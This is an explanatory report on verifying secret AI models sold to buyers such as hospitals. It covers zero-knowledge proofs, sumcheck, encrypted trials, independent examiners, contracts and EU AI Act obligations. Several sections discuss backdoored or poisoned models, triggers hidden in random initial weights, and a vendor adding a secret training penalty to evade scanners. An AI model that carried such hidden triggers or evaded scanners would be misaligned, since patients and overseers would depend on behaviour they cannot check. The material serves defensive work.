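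Practical systems commit to whole tables of weights at once. The vendor can later *open* such a commitment at chosen positions, which means proving what it contains there (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026). The vendor commits to the weights once and reuses the commitment for every query.

### One query from the heart monitor

A microcontroller is too weak to produce these proofs, so suppose the hospital's monitor sends its recordings to the vendor's server.

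1. Before the sale, the vendor rounds the weights to whole numbers and commits to them. The hospital stores the commitment with its approval of the model.
2. The monitor sends ten seconds of heart signal. The vendor's server runs the network and returns "alarm".
3. The vendor repeats the calculation in the arithmetic used for the proof and commits to the intermediate values.
4. For each layer, the vendor proves that the weighted sums are correct, using a method called *sumcheck*.
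5. For the non-linear functions, both sides use a public table of valid inputs and outputs. For the function $\max(0, z)$, it contains pairs such as (−3, 0) and (5, 5). The vendor proves that every pair it used is in the table without revealing which ones.
6. The hospital's computer checks the proof against the stored commitment, the recording it sent and the answer it received.

Sumcheck saves the hospital from redoing the additions. Suppose the vendor claims that 2, 1, 4 and 3 add up to 10. These are the values of $f(a,b) = 2 + 2a - b$ when $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1.

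In the first round, the vendor adds up $f(a,0)$ and $f(a,1)$ and sends the resulting formula, $3 + 4a$. The hospital checks that the formula's values at $a = 0$ and $a = 1$, which are 3 and 7, add up to 10. It then picks a random value, $a = 5$, where the formula gives 23. In the second round, the vendor sends $f(5,b) = 12 - b$. The hospital checks that the values at $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, which are 12 and 11, add up to 23. It then picks $b = 7$, where the formula gives 5. Finally, the vendor opens its commitment at $(5,7)$, and the hospital confirms that $f(5,7) = 5$.

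If the vendor had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a false formula, such as $3 + 5a$. This agrees with the true one only at $a = 0$. The hospital picks from an enormous range of numbers, so it almost certainly picks one where the formulas differ, and the vendor's error carries through to the final check. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 280,000 terms takes only 19 rounds. (This simple version leaks partial sums, which zero-knowledge systems hide.)

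*NanoZK* (2026) describes a system that proves each layer's computation separately, so that many computers can share the work. Hashes of the values passing between layers link the proofs.

The hospital doesn't learn the weights, but it usually learns the architecture, because both sides need it to set up the proof. The vendor sees the patient's recording. Zero-knowledge proofs don't stop the hospital from using the model's answers to train a copy.

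### How long a proof takes

Producing a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation itself, according to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026). The proof has to account for every intermediate value. Many proof systems also use numbers about 256 bits long, while AI processors are built for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. Checking a proof is much faster, usually taking between a few milliseconds and a few seconds.

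In the table, the first row comes from *Jolt Atlas* (2026) and the others from Xia and colleagues' review of published results.

| Model | Hardware | Task | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model, 250,000 parameters | MacBook Pro with M3 chip | One run | 14 seconds |
| GPT-2 | Server with a Xeon 6126 processor | One run on a short text | 21.8 seconds |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Server without a graphics processor | A whole generated text | About 0.34 seconds per token at best |
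| Language model, 13 billion parameters | One A100 with 40 GB | One run on 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds |

The systems use different security levels and numerical precision, so these figures can't be used to rank them. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to proving time. *ZKTorch* (2025), which Xia and colleagues list as running on ordinary processors, reports 1,398 seconds for GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. It reports 6,271 seconds for ResNet-50, an image network with only about 26 million. One likely reason is that an image network applies the same weights at many positions in a picture.

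Xia and colleagues also mention a faster result that a company published on its blog without peer review. The company claims to prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. That would be about 20 times faster per token than the 13-billion-parameter result, even though the model is larger.

A network for a small device could have about as many parameters as the *Jolt Atlas* model. If its proofs also took 14 seconds, the monitor would have to sound the alarm before it received the proof.

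### Asking for proof of only some answers

The hospital can reduce the cost by asking for proof of only a random sample of answers. The vendor has to sign each recording and answer before it knows which ones the hospital will pick. If a share $q$ of the answers could not have come from the agreed model, the chance of finding at least one in $k$ checks is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

With $q = 10\%$, 29 checks give a 95% chance. At 14 seconds each, the proofs would take less than seven minutes.

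A vendor that substitutes a cheaper model can still pass some checks. When the hospital asks for a proof, the vendor can run the agreed model and, if it gives the same answer, prove that answer. Suppose the cheaper model handles 10% of recordings and agrees with the real one on 95% of them. Then the vendor can't prove 0.5% of all answers, and the hospital needs about 600 checks, or two hours and 20 minutes of proving, to be confident of finding one. But these are the answers that the substitution changed, so failure to prove one is much more direct evidence than an unusual result in a statistical test of the service.

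Anchuri and colleagues have a faster check, which takes milliseconds. The provider commits to every value calculated inside the network. The buyer then picks a random output neuron, follows a random path back to the input, and recalculates each neuron on the way. In tests with the image network ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B, this detected models that behaved very differently from the agreed one. However, to recalculate a neuron with 1,000 inputs, the buyer has to see its 1,000 weights, so the check isn't zero-knowledge, and repeated checks would gradually reveal more of the model.

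### Why a backdoored model can pass

Let $W$ be the committed weights, $x$ an input and $y$ the answer. A proof of inference establishes that

$$y = f_W(x)$$

This is a statement about one input. Calling the model harmless means that $f_W(x)$ is acceptable for every input the model might receive, including those with a trigger that only the attacker knows.

Proving that the agreed model produced an answer doesn't show that the model is harmless. Suppose the vendor plants a backdoor in the heart model and then commits to it. A patient's signal contains the trigger, and the monitor stays silent during a dangerous rhythm. The vendor can still produce a valid proof of that answer, because the agreed model did give it. An enclave would likewise attest to the right hash.

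Proof of identity still makes other checks more useful. If an expert examined the model behind a commitment, the hospital can confirm that today's answer came from the same model. If that model produces bad results, the vendor can't claim that someone else replaced it.

### Proving how the vendor trained the model

A vendor could prove how its weights were trained, as well as which weights it used. It would commit to the training data and the weights, then prove that the declared training method produces those weights from that data. This would expose a vendor that edited the weights by hand or added a secret penalty to the training loss to evade a scanner.

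A proof of training doesn't show that the data was clean. If the vendor commits to poisoned data, training on it exactly as claimed can still produce a backdoor. Someone has to inspect the data, or the vendor has to prove that the data meets agreed rules. A proof that covers only fine-tuning also doesn't show what was already in the base model.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that a proof of training has to cover much more than a proof of inference, including the gradients, the optimiser's stored values and the random selection of examples. *VeriLoRA* (2025) describes a system that proves a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it changes only a small set of added weights. According to Xia and colleagues, each step takes between 122 and 249 seconds to prove for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, on one A100 with 80 GB. A run of 1,000 steps would take 34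 to 69 hours to prove.

### Why the proof must cover the random numbers

Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order. Goldwasser et al. and Bogdanov et al. both hid backdoors in the random weights alone. A proof that accepted those weights as given would certify their models as correctly trained.

The vendor and hospital can prevent this by choosing the random numbers together:

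1. The vendor commits to the data, the training settings and a secret random string, such as 1011.
2. The hospital then sends its own random string, such as 0110.
3. The vendor combines them by writing 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101.
4. A public algorithm expands this result, called the seed, into all the random numbers that training needs. The vendor's proof covers this expansion and every use of the numbers.

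The vendor can't control the seed because it fixed its string before seeing the hospital's. The hospital can't control the seed either, and doesn't learn it. The proof must cover the conversion of random bits into starting weights, since the vendor could otherwise use a slightly different distribution from the one it declared. The hospital also needs to record every attempt. Otherwise, the vendor could keep abandoning runs and asking for new strings until it got a seed that suited it.

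### Encrypted trials before purchase

Before buying, the hospital mainly wants to know whether the model works on its own patients. If the vendor sends the model for a trial, the hospital could keep it without paying. If the hospital sends its test recordings to the vendor instead, the vendor could have cardiologists label them and pass off the labels as the model's output.

Amorós, Hafiz and colleagues, in *Gimme That Model!*, sketched a way around this at a Microsoft bootcamp in 2019. It uses homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. In a toy version, the hospital's secret key is 1,001. It encrypts 3 by adding a random multiple of the key, for example $3 + 7 \times 1{,}001 = 7{,}010$. The vendor multiplies this by its weight, 2, and returns 14,020. The hospital divides by 1,001 and keeps the remainder, 6, which is $2 \times 3$. The vendor never saw the 3, and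 the remainder is the model's answer. (This version is easy to break. Real schemes add random noise, which makes them secure but much slower.)

The full protocol has nine steps:

1. The vendor chooses encryption settings that suit its model.
2. It sends them to the hospital, along with the required data format.
3. The hospital checks that the settings are secure and creates its keys.
4. It encrypts its test recordings and sends them.
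5. The vendor runs the model on the encrypted recordings and returns encrypted answers.
6. The hospital decrypts the answers and measures the accuracy.
7. If it is satisfied, it pays.
8. The vendor delivers the model.
9. The hospital runs the delivered model on the same recordings and compares the answers.

The vendor can't read the recordings, so it can't label them or tailor the delivered model to them. But the last step checks the model only on those recordings, so a backdoored model would pass if none of them contained the trigger. The protocol also requires identical answers, although Amorós and colleagues acknowledge that the encrypted calculation is slightly less precise. In practice, the hospital would have to allow small differences. To convince a court that the vendor had delivered a different model, the hospital would also need the vendor's signature on the encrypted answers.

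The hospital could try to copy the model during the trial, so the vendor has to limit the number of queries. Amorós and colleagues suggest allowing fewer than one query per 100 parameters in the neural network. For a network with 280,000 weights, that allows almost 2,800 recordings. If the model is right about 90% of the time, the hospital could measure its accuracy to within about one percentage point. A rare rhythm might appear in only a few of the recordings, so the hospital would learn much less about how well the model recognises it.

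Amorós and colleagues give no timings for the protocol, but they argue that a slow trial is acceptable because nobody needs the answers immediately. An enclave could run a similar trial much faster, but both sides would then have to trust its hardware.

### Testing a committed model

Zero-knowledge proofs can also verify a test score. Amorós and colleagues rejected them for trials because the buyer would have to show its test data to the vendor. That is still a problem if the data are patients' records, but the vendor can't pass off human answers as the model's if it has to prove that the answers came from weights it committed to earlier.

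In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an auditor first states what it will measure and what score is acceptable, and the vendor then commits to the weights. The auditor chooses the test texts only after this commitment, and the vendor proves the model's score on them. The auditor could, for example, measure how well the model predicts medical text or compare its errors on two groups of patients.

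On a 40 GB A100 GPU, the estimated proving time was 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof took less than half a second. These times are sums of separate measurements on artificial data, not the measured time of a complete proof for a real model. They cover a single text of 512 tokens. At 131 seconds each, 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours.

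Liang and colleagues warn that their certificate covers one stated property and doesn't guarantee safety more broadly. An auditor could test for harmful answers, but the certificate would cover only the texts chosen for the test. The certified version of the model has weights rounded to whole numbers, so the buyer has to make sure it receives that version.

### An examiner who sees the weights

The vendor can instead let an independent examiner inspect the model under a secrecy agreement. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which someone outside the vendor looks inside the model for hidden behaviour. It could work as follows:

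1. The hospital and the vendor agree on an examiner, the tests and what the report may disclose.
2. The vendor opens the weights, training records and software to the examiner on an isolated computer.
3. The examiner measures accuracy, scans for backdoors and investigates anything suspicious.
4. The examiner calculates a hash of the exact model and software, and signs a report that includes it.
5. The hospital accepts only a model whose attestation matches the hash. If it plans to use zero-knowledge proofs, the examiner also has to confirm that the vendor's commitment contains the same weights.

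Without the last two steps, the vendor could show the examiner a clean model and deliver another.

The hospital learns only what is in the report, so it has to trust the examiner's skill and honesty. An examiner that the vendor pays and hopes to keep as a client may be reluctant to report bad news. The vendor has to trust the examiner not to leak the weights. Its staff also have to spend time on the examination, and the examiner has to repeat at least part of it after every update.

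An examiner can try everything that a buyer with white-box access can, and faces the same limits. Access to the training records helps against poisoned data because the examiner can look for the poisoned examples directly, but a dishonest vendor can falsify the records unless it also proves that it trained the model as they describe.

A cautious vendor could run the examiner's scanner inside an enclave and release only the results, so the examiner would never handle the weights. But the examiner would have to choose its tests in advance and would find it harder to follow up an unexpected result.

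### How the four arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Dishonest vendor | Dishonest buyer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attested enclave | Exposes a substituted model unless the vendor forges the attestation. Does not expose a backdoor in the agreed model. | Hides the weights unless the buyer can break the hardware. Does not stop copying through answers. | Exposes changes to the approved model or program. Keeps the host's administrators from reading the weights. |
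| Zero-knowledge proof of inference | Exposes any checked answer that the agreed model would not give. Does not expose a backdoor. | Hides the weights but usually not the architecture. Does not stop copying through answers. | Exposes altered answers when the buyer checks them. Does not stop theft from the vendor's server. |
| Encrypted trial | Exposes poor accuracy, and a different delivered model if its answers to the trial inputs differ. | Prevents the buyer from keeping the model without paying. Needs a limit on queries to hinder copying. | Hides the test data from eavesdroppers. Gives no protection after the trial. |
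| Independent examiner | May find a backdoor, but can miss one designed to escape detection. | Keeps the weights from the buyer. | Has the best chance of finding data poisoned by an outsider. Gives thieves another place to steal the weights. |

### What buyers can get today

Enclaves are in commercial use, but buyers of remote models rarely get the attestation. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. AWS and Google sell enclaves in which customers can run their own software, but none of the four offers attested answers through its ordinary model service. Google's on-premises version of Gemini does run inside confidential virtual machines. Ansari attributes the gap to product decisions rather than missing technology, and thinks the companies could close it within two or three years.

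None of the four companies offers zero-knowledge proofs of inference. Ansari places these among technologies that typically need another five to ten years of research, because producing proofs for the largest models is still far too slow and expensive. Proofs of training are also research prototypes, and the encrypted-trial protocol of 2019 is only a design.

Independent examination needs no new technology, since laboratories already inspect the confidential source code of products such as smart cards and gambling machines. Vendors agree to such examinations of model weights privately, so it is hard to know how many accept them. Three of the companies in Ansari's comparison have offered tools that test models and report the results, but none of them cryptographically signs the results. A buyer who receives such a report from a vendor must therefore trust that the vendor tested the model it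 is selling and reported the results honestly.

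## What do contracts and procurement rules add?

A contract can make the vendor liable for supplying a corrupted or substituted model, and the buyer liable for copying the model. It can also require the vendor to disclose facts that no test would reveal. But a clause has little effect unless someone can detect and prove a breach, so most clauses depend on the technical checks described earlier.

### Which breaches anyone would notice

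| Clause | Party it serves | Could that party notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor names its training sources and base model | Buyer | Rarely. A buyer with the weights may recognise an undeclared public base model, but can't check an account of private data. |
| The vendor supplies a fixed version | Buyer | Yes for a readable file, through its hash. Often for a remote service, unless the substitute is very similar or answers few requests. |
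| The vendor gives notice of changes | Buyer | Often, by repeating the same tests, though harmless changes also raise alarms. |
| The vendor is liable for hidden behaviour | Buyer | Only if the trigger comes to light. |
| The buyer may audit the vendor | Buyer | A refusal is obvious. False records are not. |
| The vendor may not train on the buyer's data | Buyer | Rarely. |
| The buyer may not reverse engineer or distil the model | Vendor | Sometimes on a remote service, from patterns in the queries. Rarely on the buyer's own machine. |
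| The buyer keeps the weights secret | Vendor | Sometimes, if a leaked copy turns up with that buyer's watermark. |

A clause that fixes the version needs more detail than the model's name. It can list the hashes of the weights, configuration files and wrapper for a delivered file, or the permitted settings for a remote service. If the parties also agree on a test and on the result that counts as a breach, the buyer won't have to persuade a court that a statistical alarm shows one. A fixed version also keeps its faults, so the clause needs an exception for urgent repairs, with notice and new reference answers.

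The duty to give notice should cover changes that affect only one customer, such as the silent alterations that the September 2026 advisory recommends for users suspected of copying the model. A hospital could ask its vendor to promise to block a suspicious account openly instead.

Knowing the base model helps a buyer even if it can't verify the rest of the disclosure. Scanners that subtract one set of weights from another need the base model. If someone later finds a backdoor in a popular base model, the buyer will know immediately whether its own model was built on it.

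Liability for hidden behaviour is hard to enforce. If the heart monitor stays silent during a dangerous rhythm, the hospital has to show that a backdoor caused the failure rather than an ordinary mistake by the model. The contract could make the vendor liable for any missed alarm of an agreed kind, whatever the cause, but even an honest vendor would charge more for that promise.

Simple arithmetic shows how much a clause depends on detection. Suppose a vendor saves an amount $G$ by serving a cheaper model, the buyer has a probability $p$ of proving it, and the damages are $D$. The vendor loses money on average only if

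$$pD > G$$

Licences often cap damages, for instance at one year's fees. If the cap is €500,000 and the vendor saves €100,000 by substituting another model, the prospect of damages deters it only if $p$, the probability that it has to pay them, is above 20%. A hospital that never tests the service probably won't reach that threshold, but one that regularly runs a good statistical test might, at least against a crude substitution.

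### What the agencies tell buyers to ask

The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries jointly issued *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), which gives guidance on AI supply chains. It includes a "key question" for each risk. For example, buyers should ask where the training data came from, how the vendor ensures that nobody has tampered with the data or the model, and how the vendor verifies a saved model.

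A vendor can answer these questions without revealing any weights, but a dishonest vendor can lie. If the buyer attaches the answers to the contract, a false answer is a breach in itself, and the buyer doesn't have to prove that it led to harm.

The agencies also suggest contract terms: limits on training with the buyer's data, separate cloud storage, audit rights, continuity of service, and a written division of security responsibilities. A vendor that keeps its model secret could accept all of these, as long as the audit covers its security practices or an independent examiner inspects the weights.

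Other advice in the guidance depends on the model being open. In a *reproducible build*, the developer releases a model's components and build instructions so that users can build the model themselves and compare checksums. A vendor that did this would be handing over its product. The agencies also recommend pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use to disrupt hidden malware. The buyer would need the weights to do this, and clean fine-tuning left several of the backdoors described earlier intact.

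One suggested defence is to train several models on the same problem and compare them (an ensemble method), since a corrupted one may give noticeably different answers. A buyer could adapt this to secret models by licensing models from two vendors and investigating where they disagree. The buyer would have to pay for two licences, and the method fails if both vendors started from the same corrupted base model or if no input in the comparison triggers the corrupted behaviour.

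### What the industry group recommends

The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group whose contributors include staff of model vendors such as Google and Cohere and of likely buyers such as PayPal. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) recommends a manifest of training data that records:

- each source and its exact version
- where the data came from
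- checksums of the contents
- how much of each source the developer used
- every transformation of the raw data

The developer should also keep a tamper-proof record of each data source's share of the training, because someone could corrupt a model by increasing the share of a poisoned source.

A vendor that regards the manifest as a trade secret could give the buyer only a cryptographic commitment to it and let an independent examiner check the manifest against that commitment. The vendor then couldn't change the manifest undetected after something went wrong.

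For remote services, the coalition warns that contractual boundaries can leave gaps in what the customer sees. It recommends that service agreements include specific security requirements and that customers keep the vendor's certificates and audit reports. It also recommends *model cards*, standard documents that describe a model's uses, performance and limits. It plans a format for developers to sign their claims. A vendor can supply all of these while keeping its model secret. However, a signature on a performance claim proves who made the claim, not that the claim is true.

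The coalition wants organisations to test third-party applications thoroughly enough to confirm the "absence of malicious code or backdoor functionality" before deploying them, but no known test can confirm this for neural networks in general. Signing a contract that repeats this wording is risky for a buyer, because the vendor could later argue that the buyer had accepted responsibility for finding any backdoor.

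### What EU law requires vendors to disclose

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires some of these disclosures. Its strictest rules apply to *high-risk* systems, which include many medical devices and software that assesses people's creditworthiness. The *provider* of a system is, roughly, the organisation that develops it or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name.

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Compliance includes protecting the system, where appropriate, against poisoned data and corrupted pre-trained components, so the provider has grounds to ask a model vendor about both.

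Lawmakers strengthened this duty in 2026. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported a provisional deal to extend duties of cooperation to providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models. The regulation that followed, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added "AI model" to the supplies covered by Article 25(4). This may have changed little in substance, since CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report by a Brussels think tank, already counted models among the components covered. The regulation also introduced fines for breaches, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

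The duty doesn't always benefit the organisation that uses the model. A bank that commissions a loan model and runs it under its own name is the provider, so it can demand an agreement with the developer. When a hospital buys a finished heart monitor, the manufacturer is normally the provider and receives the model vendor's information. The hospital gets instructions for use, but has to negotiate access to information about the base model or the training data in its contract with the manufacturer.

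A hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system, perhaps by retraining it, becomes a provider. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The same duty applies when a customer turns an ordinary system, such as a general chatbot, into a high-risk one, unless the original provider has clearly stated, for instance with a sentence in its terms, that customers must not do so.

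Separate rules in Article 53 apply to general-purpose models. Their providers must give documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. It includes the architecture, the number of parameters, and the type and origin of the training data. The 2026 amendments left this article unchanged. (Fine-tuning such a model can make a company the provider of a new one. A&O Shearman's *AI and accountability*, an article from early 2025, called the threshold uncertain. The European Commission has since suggested one-third of the computing used to train the original, far more than a hospital would use.)

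None of these provisions expressly entitles a buyer to the weights. They give buyers more information but no way to verify it.

### How the Act protects the vendor's secrets

Article 53 expressly preserves trade secrets, so a vendor may try to describe its architecture and data only in general terms. Article 25 is less clear. Its paragraph on trade secrets, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk (*Article 25*), covers the duties towards new providers but doesn't mention the written agreement with suppliers. However, recital 88, an explanatory passage that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes suppliers as helping "without compromising their own intellectual property rights or trade secrets".

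A recital guides how courts read a law but doesn't create a rule. A vendor would probably still succeed in refusing to hand over its weights, because the agreement has to cover only what is necessary, and an independent examiner or an attested enclave might meet the same need without them. A vendor that refused every form of testing would have a weaker case. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these contracts, which could settle some of these disputes.

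### When the rules apply

According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026. They postponed the rules on high-risk systems, including Article 25.

| Rule | Example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | A language model that a hospital builds into its own software | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released before that date |
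| Article 25, for the uses listed in the Act | A bank's loan model | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 25, for products under EU safety laws | A heart monitor | 2 August 2028 |

If a manufacturer first sells a type of monitor before August 2028, it can keep selling that type under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Commission can also limit Article 25 for medical devices and similar products where existing product laws protect people equally well, and it has until August 2027 to decide how. Until these dates, a hospital that wants such information about a monitor's model must rely mainly on its contract and on existing medical-device law.

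### When extraction breaks trade-secret law

Model weights can be a trade secret under American and EU law if they are valuable because they are secret and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. A vendor that ships its weights unencrypted to the public, as many phone-app developers in Sun and colleagues' survey did, may struggle to meet the second condition.

American federal trade secret law expressly permits reverse engineering, and the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets lets people study and test a product they lawfully possess unless they have a valid duty not to. Whether a customer may lawfully extract the weights from a device it owns can therefore depend on whether it agreed to a contract that bans doing so.

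An American case about insurance quotes resembles model extraction. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public website and rebuild part of the database behind it. A federal appeals court held in 2020 that taking enough of the quotes could amount to stealing the database, even though anyone could request a single quote. In 2024 it upheld a finding that the defendants had misappropriated the trade secret.

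This reasoning would help a vendor whose customer had calculated a model's exact weights from its answers. It fits distillation less well, because the bot's operators obtained the secret data itself, whereas distillation doesn't recover the weights. The vendor would have to argue that the model's behaviour is the secret, even though it sells that behaviour to every customer. A claim for breach of contract is simpler, but works only against someone who accepted the terms.

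### Bans that also stop security tests

A broad ban on reverse engineering can deter a careful buyer more than a thief. Some integrity checks, such as Michscan's power measurements, use the same techniques as copying a model. A hospital's lawyers might advise against such checks, while a thief who expects to go undetected would ignore the ban.

Under EU law, a lawful user may observe, study and test how a computer program works while running it, and a contract can't remove that right. But it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as a program, and the right doesn't obviously extend to opening a device or changing the model.

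The parties can avoid much of this uncertainty by listing the tests the buyer may run. For example, the contract could allow power measurements for integrity checks, limit the number of test queries, and forbid the buyer to use the results to train another model. The query limit that Amorós and colleagues suggested for trials could be a starting point for a small network. The buyer should also keep the right to report a serious flaw to regulators and other customers, since a vendor might otherwise use a confidentiality clause to hide it.

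### When the other party can't or won't pay

A buyer may win its case and recover nothing. If it can expect to collect only a share $r$ of the damages, the condition for deterrence becomes

$$prD > G$$

If the vendor in the earlier example is close to insolvency and the buyer would recover 10% of its €500,000, the vendor's expected loss is at most €50,000. Cheating is then profitable even if the buyer is certain to catch it.

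A court judgment from one country can also be difficult to enforce in another. Arbitration often works better, because more than 170 countries have joined a convention under which their courts enforce foreign awards, but the buyer still has to find assets to seize. The vendor has the same problem with a foreign customer, and a greater one if the customer has already passed the weights to someone else, because damages don't make a leaked model secret again.

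A buyer can reduce these risks before it signs by arranging to hold back part of the price until the model has run for some time, or by requiring insurance or a guarantee from a parent company. The vendor can also deposit a copy of the model with an escrow agent, who releases it to the buyer if the vendor becomes insolvent. The vendor then has to trust the agent with its weights, and the buyer needs proof, such as a matching hash, that the deposited copy is the model it has been using. A hospital would also need the software and instructions to run the model. These measures do not make up for a missed alarm, so the hospital still needs a second way to notice a dangerous heart rhythm.
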